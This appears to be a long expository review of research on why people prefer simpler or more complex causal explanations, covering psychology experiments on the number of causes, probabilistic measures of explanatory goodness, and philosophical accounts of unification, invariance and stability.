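Ahn, Bailenson and Gordon's experiment, with 62 students in Michigan, makes it harder to attribute all of the results to the "only reason" reading. Half of the students rated the probability that an explanation was "at least part" of the actual one, which explicitly allowed for causes other than the one cited. For some events, the explanations described mechanisms, the processes that connect a cause to its effect. Kim's poor eyesight and the slick road are explanations of this type. For other events, the explanations only reported statistical patterns,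 such as that Kim has more accidents than other people, or that there were more accidents last night than on other nights.

On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated single mechanisms 4.80 on average and pairs of mechanisms 5.22. They rated single statistical patterns 3.34 and pairs of them 3.33. Ahn and colleagues suggest that people imagine the event unfolding and judge how plausible it seems. It is easy to picture a driver who cannot see well losing control on a slick road. Two statistics are harder to combine, because neither describes how the accident happened.

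The other half of the students rated a cause either by itself or after learning that the other cause was present, and their ratings showed that people don't always value an additional cause. The average rating for mechanisms fell from 4.25 to 3.73 once the other cause was established, while the average for statistical patterns hardly changed. Someone who can already explain the accident may find a second cause unnecessary. The same students might have valued that cause if they had learned of both together.

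The advantage of two causes over one also depends on which causes are combined and on the outcome being explained. Researchers had found that people rated conjunctive explanations as more probable for successes than for failures. McClure, Lalljee and colleagues (1989), in *Conjunctive Explanations of Success and Failure*, pointed out that the earlier studies had used causes that people associate with success, such as ability. When they also used causes outside the person, such as a difficult task, and goals that competed with the task, participants rated those conjunctions as more probable for failure.

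### When a less probable explanation is better

A conjunctive explanation can never be more probable than its parts, so it needs some other advantage to be better. In *Conjunctive Explanations*, Glass and Schupbach try to identify that advantage, using the example of Smith, who has died of anaphylactic shock. "Jones spiked Smith's drink with peanut oil, and Smith had a nut allergy" is a much better explanation than "Jones spiked Smith's drink with peanut oil", even though it commits the speaker to more. The shorter explanation is consistent with the allergy but doesn't mention it, which leaves the death surprising.

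They measure how good an explanation is with a formula from the statistician I. J. Good, in which H is the explanation and E the event:

goodness = log [P(E | H) / P(E)] + ½ log P(H)

The first term is larger the more H raises the probability of the event. The second is a penalty, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, and a more committed explanation has a lower prior probability. It follows that adding C2 to C1 improves the explanation only when:

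P(E | C1 and C2) / P(E | C1) > 1 / P(C2 | C1 and E)

For the invented Dartmouth students, adding the course to prestige raises the probability of accepting from 33% to 60%, so the left side is 1.8. Of the 100 students who wanted prestige and accepted, 60 also wanted the course, so the right side is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The conjunctive explanation is therefore better than prestige alone, even though only 40% of those who accepted wanted both, while 67% wanted prestige. It is also better than the course alone, where the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1.33.

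The margin is small and depends on the weight of ½. At 0.6, the formula would favour prestige alone. With a weight of 1, it always favours the more probable explanation, so it could never favour two causes over one. With a weight of 0, it would favour adding any second cause that made the event even slightly more probable. Glass and Schupbach follow Good in choosing ½, and say that any value between 0 and 1 would balance the two considerations, though differently. The formula makes the trade-off precise, but probability theory alone does not determine how much a person should care about each side.

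Glass and Schupbach apply the formula to the extinction of the dinosaurs. Some geologists think the impact of an asteroid or comet is enough to explain it, and others add massive volcanic eruptions. Supporters of the combined explanation argue that some groups of animals survived much better than others, in a pattern that an impact alone does not explain. They also cite dating evidence that the volcanic activity changed within about 50,000 years of the impact, so one may have affected the other. The survival pattern increases the benefit of adding the eruptions, and the possible link between the two causes reduces the penalty. Glass and Schupbach leave it to geologists to decide whether the benefit is large enough.

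Their account also helps explain Lombrozo's results. They prove that if one cause already makes an event certain, adding another cannot improve the explanation. So if an alien has the disease that always produces both symptoms, citing a second disease cannot explain those symptoms any better.

### Explanations from Reddit

Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2017) studied what people value in explanations written for real readers. They took eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations, and chose three answers to each. Each of 235 participants read one answer and rated whether it was a "good explanation", then rated 20 other features.

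Fourteen of the 20 features were significantly related to quality. Six remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests: how well the parts fitted together, how well written the answer was, whether it had gaps, whether it seemed true, whether most people would agree with its general rule, and whether there were other possible explanations. People gave higher ratings to the answers they found more complex, although the researchers had expected them to prefer simpler ones.

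To find out what made an answer complex, the researchers drew a causal diagram of each answer and counted its unexplained causes, the same count used to measure root simplicity. Answers with more unexplained causes got higher ratings. The table shows some of the correlations with quality, where 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

| Feature of the answer | Correlation with quality |
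|---|---|
| Parts fit together | 0.82 |
| Well written | 0.79 |
| Has gaps | −0.65 |
| Number of unexplained causes | 0.64 |
| Number of words | 0.60 |
| Rated complexity | 0.49 |
| Fits what the reader already knows | 0.47 |
| Average number of steps from an unexplained cause to the event | 0.08 |

There were only 24 answers, and they differed in many ways at once, so the correlations cannot show that people liked the extra causes themselves. Rated complexity was also not among the six features that remained significant after the strict correction.

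The second experiment varied the number of causes directly. For each of six questions, the researchers wrote two answers, A and B, with different causes, and combined them into a third. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* quotes one of the questions, about why China's population wasn't decreasing after 35 years of the one-child policy. Answer A was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. Answer B was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. Each of the 90 participants read one of the three answers to each question.

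For all six questions, the combined answer got a higher average rating than A and B taken together, and 75 of the 90 participants gave higher average ratings to the combined answers they read than to the others. The combined answer also got a higher average rating than the better of its two parts on every question, which is a tougher test, but this difference was significant for only three questions and close to significant for a fourth. For the other two, about plague and vaccines, one part alone was rated nearly as high.

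The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests that participants may simply have learned that such events have many causes. Before reading each answer, they had rated how many reasons a good one should give, from 1 (a single reason) to 7 (many). The averages ranged from 3.8 to 5.7, so they expected several. But they thought most of the combined answers contained more causes than a good answer needed, and they still rated these answers highly. Other psychologists have since tested whether people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event.

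Zemla and colleagues think people want the causes to make the event seem inevitable. This resembles the earlier suggestion that participants were judging the likelihood of John's decision. If they are right, people should stop preferring more causes once the event is equally likely under both explanations, but they did not test this in 2017. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports a related result. Suppose a struck match lights in one room but not in another, which has no oxygen. One could explain the flame by the oxygen alone, which differs between the rooms, or by the oxygen and the striking together. In situations like this, people preferred the joint explanation, which cites enough causes to produce the effect.

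Readers who judge whether the causes would be enough to produce the effect may not ask whether those causes are real. Zemla and colleagues noticed that one answer in their study attributed China's population growth partly to a falling death rate, when the rate had risen slightly under the one-child policy. This is not a clear-cut error, because an ageing population can have more deaths per 1,000 people even while people live longer. But participants had no way to check, and the researchers suggest that they took the causes on trust.

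### Adding the mechanism

The Reddit answers mostly described how their causes worked, whereas Lombrozo's students had only the names of diseases and their symptoms. In *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* (2023), Zemla, Sloman and colleagues tested whether this difference helps to account for the different results. Across five experiments, they found that people were less inclined to favour the explanation with fewer causes when the explanations included mechanisms.

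The researchers suggest that people have two ways to judge an explanation. When people are given competing causes and little else, they often ask which is more likely to be correct, and explanations with fewer causes tend to do well. When they are also given a mechanism, they can assess how a cause produces its effect. An explanation with more causes has more of these connections to describe, so it can provide a fuller account and a greater sense of understanding. Johnson and colleagues make the compatible proposal that people take complexity as a sign that an explanation fits the facts well.

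People value mechanisms, but they sometimes mistake a technical description for one, so an explanation can make them feel they understand more when they don't. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 (very unsatisfying) to 3 (very satisfying). The good explanations came from the original researchers or from textbooks, and the bad ones restated the finding without giving any mechanism. People rated the good ones higher, with an average of 0.58 compared with −0.13 for the bad ones. But adding neuroscience that was irrelevant to the explanation also raised the average rating, from 0.11 to 0.34. In a second study, people chose between a good and a bad explanation and usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

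### Length and the appearance of expertise

The combined answers in the 2017 experiment were about twice as long as their parts, and participants rated them as more detailed, so people may have preferred them for their length. Weisberg and colleagues tested length separately by adding superfluous wording about psychology to some explanations and shortening others that contained neuroscience. People gave some credit for words that explained nothing, rating the longer versions 0.34 on average and the shorter ones 0.12. That difference of 0.22 points is a little under a third of the difference between good and bad explanations.

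However, when the researchers analysed the four psychological findings separately, the effect was statistically significant for only one. Women rated the long explanations higher than the short ones (0.38 versus −0.03), but men did not, and the researchers had no explanation for this difference. Ahn and colleagues' experiment with Kim is also evidence that length alone does not explain the higher ratings. Joining two statistical patterns about doubled the length of the text, as joining two mechanisms did, but did not raise the ratings.

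In the Reddit answers, length and the number of unexplained causes each predicted quality when the researchers included both in one analysis, with partial correlations of 0.52 and 0.51. When they added how well written people found the answers, the correlation for length fell to 0.26 and was no longer significant, while the correlation for causes fell to 0.43 and narrowly missed significance. With 24 answers, the analysis had little power to separate three features that tend to occur together. A better test would compare answers of equal length, some that cite a second cause and others that say more about the first. Neither of the 2017 experiments did this.

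Alternatively, people may prefer explanations with more causes because these make the author look like an expert. People did tend to think experts had written the more complex Reddit answers (a correlation of 0.55). But when the researchers controlled for perceived expertise, the number of unexplained causes and the number of words still predicted quality. Their direct test of whether complexity improved ratings by making the author seem more expert did not reach significance.

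Extra causes might also improve an explanation only because they explain more effects. The researchers allowed for this by counting the effects in each diagram and asking participants how much the answer explained. The correlation between unexplained causes and quality hardly changed, at 0.63. A second cause might still tell readers more about the same event, but this is consistent with the case for more causes, whose supporters say that an explanation with one cause often leaves out something people want to know.

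### How far root simplicity removes the conflict

Part of the disagreement disappears if people dislike unexplained causes but don't mind intermediate steps. For example, one explanation of why leaves change colour in autumn is that their chlorophyll breaks down. A fuller explanation adds that shorter days lead the tree to stop replacing its chlorophyll, so the green fades and other colours show. This has more steps but still only one unexplained cause, the shorter days. People can therefore learn the mechanism without giving up root simplicity, and Pacer and Lombrozo's results with the diamond structure suggest that people accept extra causes when these don't add unexplained ones.

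In the Reddit results, by contrast, people gave higher ratings to answers with more unexplained causes, and the average number of intermediate steps made almost no difference. In the second experiment too, the combined answers added separate causes of the same event, such as exemptions from the one-child policy and longer lives. Root simplicity counts each of these causes against the explanation, so it predicts the opposite of what the researchers found.

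Differences between the tasks may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Students diagnosing Lombrozo's alien had to choose between one disease and two, and decide which explanation was true. Readers of the combined answer about China kept everything in answer A and could assume that all the causes were real. The same person could easily prefer one disease in the first task and want every cause in the second.

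## When the preference for few causes reverses

Diagnosing Lombrozo's alien differs from reading about China's population in many ways, and psychologists disagree about which difference explains the reversal. Some point to how reliably the causes produce their effects, some to how complex the event is, and others to how the causes and effects are connected.

### Two rules of thumb that pull in opposite directions

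Johnson and colleagues think that people take few causes as a sign that an explanation has a high prior probability, and many causes as a sign that it has a high likelihood, because more causes have more opportunities to produce each of the facts. The researchers call these rules of thumb opponent heuristics.

Suppose a shop has lost both customers and staff. Bad management could explain both losses, or a new competitor may have taken the customers while low pay drove away the staff. Someone begins with prior odds of 4 to 1 in favour of bad management, about the size of the bias that Lombrozo estimated. If bad management leads to both losses 15% of the time, and the competitor and low pay together do so 75% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2:

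posterior odds = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8

The odds are now 0.8 to 1, so the explanation with two causes is slightly more probable. Any likelihood ratio below 0.25 would have had this effect. In Lombrozo's experiments the ratio was always 1, so a better fit could never outweigh the prior odds.

People rarely know such figures, so Johnson and colleagues think they need rules of thumb. A single fixed rule, such as "expect two causes", would be easy to apply but would not adapt to the subject matter. With two rules, a person can rely more on one or the other as the situation changes.

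To test for the two rules directly, the researchers described invented diseases of elves and other creatures to 80 people, without giving any probabilities. Some participants judged whether a randomly selected elf was more likely to have one disease that can cause both symptoms or two diseases that can each cause one. Others were told that one elf had the single disease and another had the pair, and judged which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms. On a scale from −5 (one disease) to 5 (two diseases), the averages were −2.19 for the first question and 1.41 for the second, so people favoured two causes when the question was only about fit.

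### Unreliable causes

If people use complexity to guess at likelihoods, they should rely on it less when causes always produce their effects. In their second study, Johnson and colleagues gave each participant one case in which the diseases always produced their symptoms and three in which they sometimes failed to. They kept the likelihoods of the two explanations about equal. For example, in one case the single disease caused both symptoms 80% of the time, and each of the other two diseases caused its own symptom 90% of the time, so the pair produced both symptoms 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Under Bayes' rule, people's answers should therefore have been about the same in all four cases.

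They did answer differently, with an average of −3.81 when the diseases always worked, and −3.00, −2.50 and −2.48 when the diseases in the pair worked 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The preference hardly changed between the last two cases, even though the gap between the printed percentages kept growing, from 10 points to 20. This suggests that people weren't just comparing those percentages, which were higher for the diseases in the pair.

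In the third study, participants estimated probabilities, and one of the explanations included three diseases. When the researchers replaced the word "always" with "sometimes", the average probability given to the single disease fell from 67.9% to 62.6%. The average rose from 20.8% to 24.4% for the pair of diseases and from 12.6% to 13.6% for the three diseases.

These shifts are modest, and none produced an overall preference for more causes. They could also mean that people became less sure of their answers and moved towards the middle of the scale. In a follow-up experiment, people rated the two explanations separately from 0 to 100. Unreliable causes lowered the single disease's rating from 79.9 to 73.5 and raised the pair's from 38.1 to 44.8, so both moved towards 50.

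Another follow-up is awkward for the theory. People should rely most on a rule of thumb when they have no exact figures, but replacing the percentages with "many, but not all" strengthened the preference for one disease (−2.90, compared with −2.00). Johnson and colleagues reasonably reply that the vague wording gave people a good reason to favour one disease. If "many" means 80% for every disease, the single disease produces both symptoms 80% of the time and the pair only 64% of the time.

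### Physical and social events

People are also more likely to expect several causes for social events than for physical ones. Johnson and colleagues asked 80 people whether events such as a subatomic particle's behaviour or a volleyball team's success were more likely to have one cause or several. On a scale from −5 (one) to 5 (several), the average was −0.26 for physical events and 2.97 for social ones.

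The researchers took the events from 12 cases in their main experiments, which had the same structure as the elf diseases. In a physical case, a "UV scatter effect" could explain two odd patterns in ultraviolet waves, or two other effects could each explain one. In a social case, "Collective Flourishing" could explain a volleyball team's good teamwork and its positive reinforcement, or mutual trust and precise leadership could each explain one. Separate groups judged the prior probabilities, the likelihoods and the explanations. Negative numbers in the table mean that the judgments favoured one cause.

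| Judgement | Physical | Biological | Artefacts | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | −1.11 | −0.90 | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Best explanation, causes always work | −2.76 | −2.59 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Best explanation, causes sometimes fail | −2.15 | −2.15 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

The preference for one cause was weakest for social events, as the researchers had predicted. Judging by the first two rows, though, it should have reversed there. People thought one cause and two were about equally probable beforehand and that two fitted better, but those who chose an explanation still leaned towards one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the exact percentages in the last two rows discouraged people from using complexity as a clue to fit. That would also explain why readers of real answers about history and social policy, who see no percentages, want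 more causes than these participants did.

### A change of wording

Studies have not always found that people see complex explanations as a better fit. When Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked for likelihoods in 2022, people gave the single disease an average of 81% and the pair 66%, the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues had found. The supplementary materials for *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* report a further experiment, in which 571 people read either the original wording or the new one. People rated the pair 6.4 points higher out of 100 with the original wording, but rated the single disease 7.4 points higher with the new wording.

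The original text used a separate sentence for each symptom the single disease can cause, while the new text put both symptoms in one sentence and also said which symptom each of the other diseases never causes. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suspect that the single sentence led people to think of the symptoms as occurring together. If a disease causes each of two symptoms 80% of the time, both will appear in 64% of cases when the symptoms are independent, but in up to 80% when they tend to occur together. Participants also tended to give the single disease a higher relative likelihood if they thought its symptoms went together more than the pair's did, though the correlation was only 0.15.

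This can explain why one disease seemed a better fit under the new wording, but not why two seemed better under the original. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo accept that people may treat complexity as a sign of fit, but other assumptions can easily outweigh that sign.

### Matching the complexity of the event

In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. An alien's two symptoms call for a simple explanation, for example, while a country's population trend calls for a more complex one. As preliminary evidence, they asked new participants to rate the complexity of the questions that Zemla and colleagues had used in 2017. Zemla's participants had wanted more complex answers to the questions that the new participants rated as more complex.

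In their first study, they presented 286 people with four stories, such as one about a university having a great year. The complex version gave three signs of success: a first top-twenty ranking, good job prospects for graduates and a strong incoming class. The simple version gave only one. People rated how complex a satisfying explanation would be on a scale from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.59 for complex versions and 4.95 for simple ones.

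In the second study, 201 people wrote their own explanations. Independent raters scored explanations of complex events about half a point higher for complexity on a ten-point scale. These explanations were also longer (31 words compared with 26), mostly because people said more about the causes they gave. They did not cite significantly more causes (1.29 compared with 1.26).

The third study asked 523 people how satisfied they were with a sample of these explanations. For each extra point of rated complexity, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points when the event was complex and by 0.24 when it was simple. The difference supports matching, but if people wanted only a match, very complex explanations of simple events should lower satisfaction, and on average they raised it. Lim and Oppenheimer conclude that people like complexity in general and also like an explanation's complexity to match the event's.

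More details in a story might lead people to expect a longer explanation, so the fourth study kept the number of details at two. It had 253 new participants, and the details were both good, both bad, or mixed, as when a university rose in the rankings but had another result that was poor. People expected the mixed events to need more complex explanations than the others (5.67 versus 5.15).

The four studies show that people expect more elaborate explanations for more complex events. They are weaker evidence about the number of causes. No study varied how many causes the explanations cited, and when people wrote their own explanations, the number of causes stayed the same. An explanation of why a single disease produces two symptoms could be elaborate enough to match a complex event and still cite only one cause.

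Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that matching may come from the trade-off that Johnson and colleagues describe, because simple explanations have more difficulty fitting complex events. In a pre-test, people considered simple explanations more probable and complex ones a better fit. However, Lim and Oppenheimer could not interpret the results of the studies that tested the trade-off itself, so they leave the reason for matching open.

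### How causes connect to effects

The two lines of research also used different causal structures, since Lombrozo's alien had two symptoms and China's population is one outcome. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2019) compared three such structures in a study of 544 adults, each of whom read one simple and one complex explanation.

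| What the explanations had to account for | Preference |
|---|---|
| Two independent effects, by one cause or by two | Strongest for one cause |
| One effect, by one cause or by two that are sufficient only together | Modest for one cause |
| One effect, by one cause or by two that are each sufficient alone | For two causes |

The preference therefore reversed when either of the two causes could have produced the effect alone. For example, someone might explain a headache by dehydration, or by poor sleep and eye strain, either of which would have been enough.

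The structure matters because it determines what a second cause adds to the fit. Suppose that every cause produces each of its effects half the time, independently. With two separate effects, a single cause produces both in 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of cases, and so do two causes with one effect each. The second cause brings no advantage. But if either of two causes can produce the same effect, the effect fails to appear only when both fail:

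1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

When one cause would produce an effect only 50% of the time, a second cause can produce it if the first fails. People who notice this have a reason to think that two causes explain the effect better than one.

That reason is usually too weak to make two causes more probable overall. When the causes are equally reliable, a second cause can at most double the chance of the effect. If all the causes are also equally common and independent, the two-cause explanation can be more probable only if each cause is present more than half the time. The causes of headaches and most other everyday events are rarer than that. People who preferred two causes were either assuming that the causes were common or judging mainly by fit.

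When Liquin and Lombrozo specified equal base rates and likelihoods for the two explanations, the preference for one cause weakened and the preference for two causes sometimes reversed. This suggests that people had been relying partly on their own assumptions about probability. The result is also hard to explain by a general taste for either simplicity or complexity, which should have stayed just as strong.

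People accept one cause in place of two only when it is enough by itself. The result for causes that are sufficient only together therefore doesn't conflict with the example of the match that lights in one room but not in another. People preferred to cite both the oxygen and the striking in that case because oxygen alone doesn't light a match.

People also don't always want every cause of a single outcome. In the first experiment of *Plural Causes* (2026), participants preferred the explanations that mentioned the most causes, but in the second they sometimes judged an explanation with two events better than one that added a third. The paper suggests that a longer list describes what happened more fully but can mislead people about which events made a difference.

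### When the causes are common

A reversal can also be justified when there are two separate effects, provided that the causes are common. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor* (2025), use an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always cause both problems, worn gears always cause the first, and a winding malfunction always causes the second. The explanations state which faults are absent as well as which are present. If each fault occurs independently in 80% of clocks, the prior probabilities are:

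spring-plugs only: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032

gears and winding only: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128

The explanation with two causes is four times as probable, because it requires one common fault to be missing instead of two. If each fault occurs in 20% of clocks, the explanation with one cause is four times as probable.

*The Edge of Ockham's Razor* reports that common causes weakened people's preference for one cause but did not reverse it. Across three studies with 982 people, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found evidence that participants tended to ignore the causes an explanation said were absent. This bias shrank when the absences were necessary for the effects, or when the researchers described them as causes with effects of their own.

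Sehl, Friedman and Denison did find reversals. According to Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, they asked 2,820 people to judge simple and complex methods either as explanations of an outcome or as ways to produce it. People preferred the simple methods for both purposes when they had no statistics. When they learned how common or reliable the causes were, the preference often weakened and reversed for both purposes. The researchers conclude that people like simple explanations for the same reason they like efficient ways of reaching a goal.

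### Drawing attention to simplicity

What an experimenter says about simplicity can also change how much people weigh it. Shimojo and colleagues found that the number of causes had no effect on Japanese students who knew the joint probabilities. They considered that the students might have lacked the concept of simplicity, or might have had it but seen no reason to use it. A neutral description of the concept should make a difference only if the students lacked it.

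The researchers therefore showed 211 new students diagrams of one cause and two causes producing the same events, and told them that the one-cause explanation had "higher Simplicity". The number of causes now accounted for roughly 1% to 3% of the variation in the students' probability estimates. Shimojo and colleagues conclude that the first group had lacked the concept of simplicity.

A more ordinary explanation is that people who have just read a lesson on simplicity assume the experimenter wants them to use it, and the word "simplicity" also sounds like praise. The students with and without the lesson took part in separate experiments, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to such a small effect.

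People's goals also affect how much they rely on simplicity. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* describes two studies in which 766 people compared an explanation with one cause and an explanation with two, aiming to be either accurate or efficient. They relied on simplicity more when aiming for accuracy, which suggests that they don't use it only to save effort.

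### An experiment to separate the accounts

A single experiment could test the three main accounts against each other. Participants would read about an invented machine and choose between two explanations of equal length, one with a single cause and one with two. The researchers would vary three things independently: whether the causes always work, whether the machine's test results are consistent or mixed, and whether it has two faults with separate causes or one fault that either cause could produce. The table shows how each change should affect people's choices.

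| Change | Opponent heuristics | Complexity matching | Causal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes become unreliable, with equal likelihoods | Towards two causes | No change | No change |
| Test results become mixed | No change | Towards two causes | No change |
| Two faults become one that either cause could produce | No change | Towards one cause | Towards two causes |

The last row is the most useful because two of the accounts make opposite predictions there. One fault is a simpler event than two, so people who match an explanation's complexity to the event's should want fewer causes for it. Liquin and Lombrozo found instead that people preferred two causes for a single effect, but a fair test of matching would also need participants to rate how complex each event seemed.

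Half of the participants should also receive matched base rates and likelihoods. If the causal structure affects people only through their assumptions about probability, its effect should disappear in this half. If the effect remained, it would mean that people want the second cause for some reason other than that it makes the explanation more likely to be true.

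## Why philosophers value generality and how they limit the causes cited

A person may want an explanation to include a second cause, or a more general one, without thinking that this makes the explanation more probable. Philosophers of science have looked for other reasons to prefer one explanation to another, usually by asking why some explanations they already take to be true give more understanding than others. One debate is about generality, and another is about how many of an event's countless causes an explanation has to mention.

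### Fewer facts to accept as given

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept as given. He was answering a possible objection that science only replaces one mystery with another, since physicists explain the behaviour of gases by the motion of molecules but cannot explain the most basic laws that molecules obey. Physicists once had to accept three separate facts about gases: the Boyle-Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature; Graham's law, which gives the rate at which gases diffuse; and the amounts of heat that different gases need to warm up. All three follow if molecules obey the laws of mechanics. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies follow from the same laws.

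Friedman's measure resembles root simplicity, because both are counts of what remains unexplained. But root simplicity counts causes in a single case, while Friedman counts laws across all of science. A doctor who diagnoses two diseases instead of one leaves an extra cause unexplained but adds no law to medicine, so Friedman's count stays the same.

The difficulty is how to count laws. Someone could join the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with "and" and claim to have reduced them to one. Friedman could not just reply that the combined sentence is several laws, because a logician can split any sentence into any number of logically independent ones. He therefore counted statements as separate only if scientists can accept them independently, meaning roughly that they can have enough evidence for one without having enough for the other. The combined sentence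 splits into laws that each have their own evidence, so joining them does not reduce the number of laws.

On Friedman's definition, a statement that splits into independently acceptable parts can never explain anything. Philip Kitcher found a counterexample in 1976. The Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics have separate evidence, but together they explain how a gas behaves when it expands without gaining or losing heat. In *Explanation = unification?*, Roche and Sober discuss this counterexample and suggest requiring that every term in the explaining statement contribute to the derivation. The two laws can then explain the expansion together, while a string of laws joined by "and" still cannot explain its own parts.

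They think a different problem is more fundamental. Suppose one law entails two others. Scientists in one laboratory have separate evidence for all three. Scientists in another have evidence only for the first law and accept the others because they follow from it. By Friedman's definition, the first law explains the others in one laboratory but not in the other. Evidence should affect whether scientists are justified in believing that one law explains another, but not whether it does. This objection is hard for Friedman to dismiss because he wanted an objective account of explanation.

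Roche and Sober also doubt that explaining several events always means unifying them. If a rose and a fire hydrant are both red, the right explanation cites a separate cause for each, and looking for a common cause is a mistake.

### Few patterns, many conclusions

Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, keeps Friedman's idea that unifying facts gives understanding, but counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. One line of a pattern might be "Organisms with two copies of A develop P", where A stands for a version of a gene and P for a trait. A biologist can fill the blanks with the sickle-cell gene and sickle-cell anaemia, then use the same pattern for other inherited conditions. The best set of explanations yields as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. Kitcher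 adds that the patterns must restrict what can go in the blanks. Otherwise a single pattern made almost entirely of blanks would fit every argument and count as the best explanation.

Kitcher also describes cases in which causal detail seems to leave out what matters most. In one party trick, a telephone cord appears to be knotted around a pair of scissors. The right first twist makes the scissors easy to free, but people who miss it can struggle for hours. Kitcher thinks the central fact in explaining why someone fails is that the shape of the loop allows only certain sequences of movements to succeed. A list of every movement and the tangle it produced would omit that fact.

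His other case is a city where, over a century, about 1.04 boys are born for every girl. The full causal history would cover every conception and pregnancy. Kitcher prefers to say that natural selection favours roughly equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age, and that more males die before reaching it. This explains the ratio in other large human populations too.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, object that Kitcher cannot distinguish a shallow explanation from something that explains nothing. Jones, a man, takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Kitcher says the pills do not explain this, because an account that cites Jones's sex is more unified. By the same reasoning, Galileo's law would explain nothing about falling bodies, because Newton's laws are more unified. If Kitcher allows that less unified accounts can still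 explain a little, he must allow that the pills do too.

### How far a relation holds

Hitchcock and Woodward avoid this problem by asking what would have happened if someone had intervened. Taking Jones off the pills would not make him pregnant, so the pills do not explain why he isn't. Giving a plant more water would change its height, so the water helps explain the height, even if the formula relating the two breaks down when a gardener floods the pot. Among relations that pass this test, those that hold over a wider range of changes give deeper explanations. People can use them to answer more questions about what would have happened under other conditions.

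Galileo's law relates the height of a fall in metres, h, to its time in seconds, t:

h = 4.9 × t²

A stone dropped from 20 metres therefore lands after √(20/4.9), or about 2.0 seconds. The law also gives the time for a fall from 10 metres, but not for a fall on Mars. Newton's laws replace the fixed number with one that depends on the planet's mass, M, and radius, R, where G is a constant:

h = ½ × (G × M / R²) × t²

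With the mass and radius of Mars, 4.9 becomes about 1.86, and the same fall takes about 3.3 seconds. The Newtonian explanation is deeper because it shows that the time also depends on the planet's mass and radius, which Galileo's law treats as fixed.

This kind of generality is different from covering more objects. If a physicist joins Galileo's law to the Boyle-Charles law, the result covers both stones and gases but doesn't further explain why the stone took two seconds. Hitchcock and Woodward make the same point with two circuits of nerve cells, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, the other in a single species of snail. If the relations that govern the two circuits hold under the same changes, they provide equally deep explanations. On Kitcher's account, the widespread circuit seems to provide the better explanation. A biologist has good reason to be pleased that a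 finding about snails also applies to people, but this doesn't further explain how the snail's circuit works.

### Breadth and guidance

Almost every causal claim fails in some circumstances. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, argue that philosophers have conflated two ways to improve such a claim under the name of stability. One, which they call breadth, is to find a related claim that holds in more circumstances. The other, which they call guidance, is to state the circumstances that the original claim needs. Breadth in this sense concerns background circumstances, not the number of observed facts a claim covers.

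They illustrate breadth with Mary, who went bungee-jumping and has a gene that makes people take risks. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" does not hold for carriers who cannot afford it or live too far away. "The gene causes risk-taking" is broader because it also holds for carriers who drive recklessly instead.

Their example for guidance is John, who has heart disease and high cholesterol. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" does not distinguish low-density cholesterol, a major risk factor, from high-density cholesterol, which is largely harmless. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" is no broader, since it applies to exactly the same cases of heart disease, but a doctor can use it to identify which patients to worry about.

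A causal claim that covers more cases can be a worse guide to action. Suppose a treatment usually works for patients with variant A of a gene. It cures some patients with variant B and makes others worse, and doctors have no practical way to predict which. "The treatment causes recovery" covers the patients with variant B who get better. "Among patients with variant A, the treatment causes recovery" leaves them out, but a doctor who relies on it will not give the treatment to the people it might harm. Blanchard and colleagues think that the choice between the two claims depends on whether the doctor cares more about maximising benefits or avoiding harm.

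The distinction matters for the number of causes because giving guidance often requires mentioning one more condition, while a broader claim can be as short as the one it replaces. It also helps explain why people value mechanisms. When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases chemicals that cross a small gap and bind to receptors on the second cell. These steps rarely occur separately, so learning about them does not lead to a broader claim, but it does show where the process can fail, for example when a drug already occupies the receptors.

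Blanchard and colleagues also find a gap in Hitchcock and Woodward's account. Suppose Jane's pregnancy caused thrombosis, the formation of clots in the blood vessels, which in turn caused a clot in her lung. Thrombosis also causes lung clots in smokers and in women on the pill, so "thrombosis causes lung clots" is broader than "pregnancy causes lung clots". But the two claims let us answer different questions about what would have happened, and neither lets us answer more than the other. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore have no reason to call the broader claim deeper.

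### Which causes to mention

None of these accounts of generality includes a rule for where to stop listing causes. John Stuart Mill argued in the 1840s that the cause of an event, strictly speaking, is the whole set of conditions that produce it. If a man eats a dish and dies, people say that the dish killed him, but his constitution and health may have been just as necessary to his death. Mill complained that people choose one condition capriciously and call it "the cause", with no scientific basis for singling it out.

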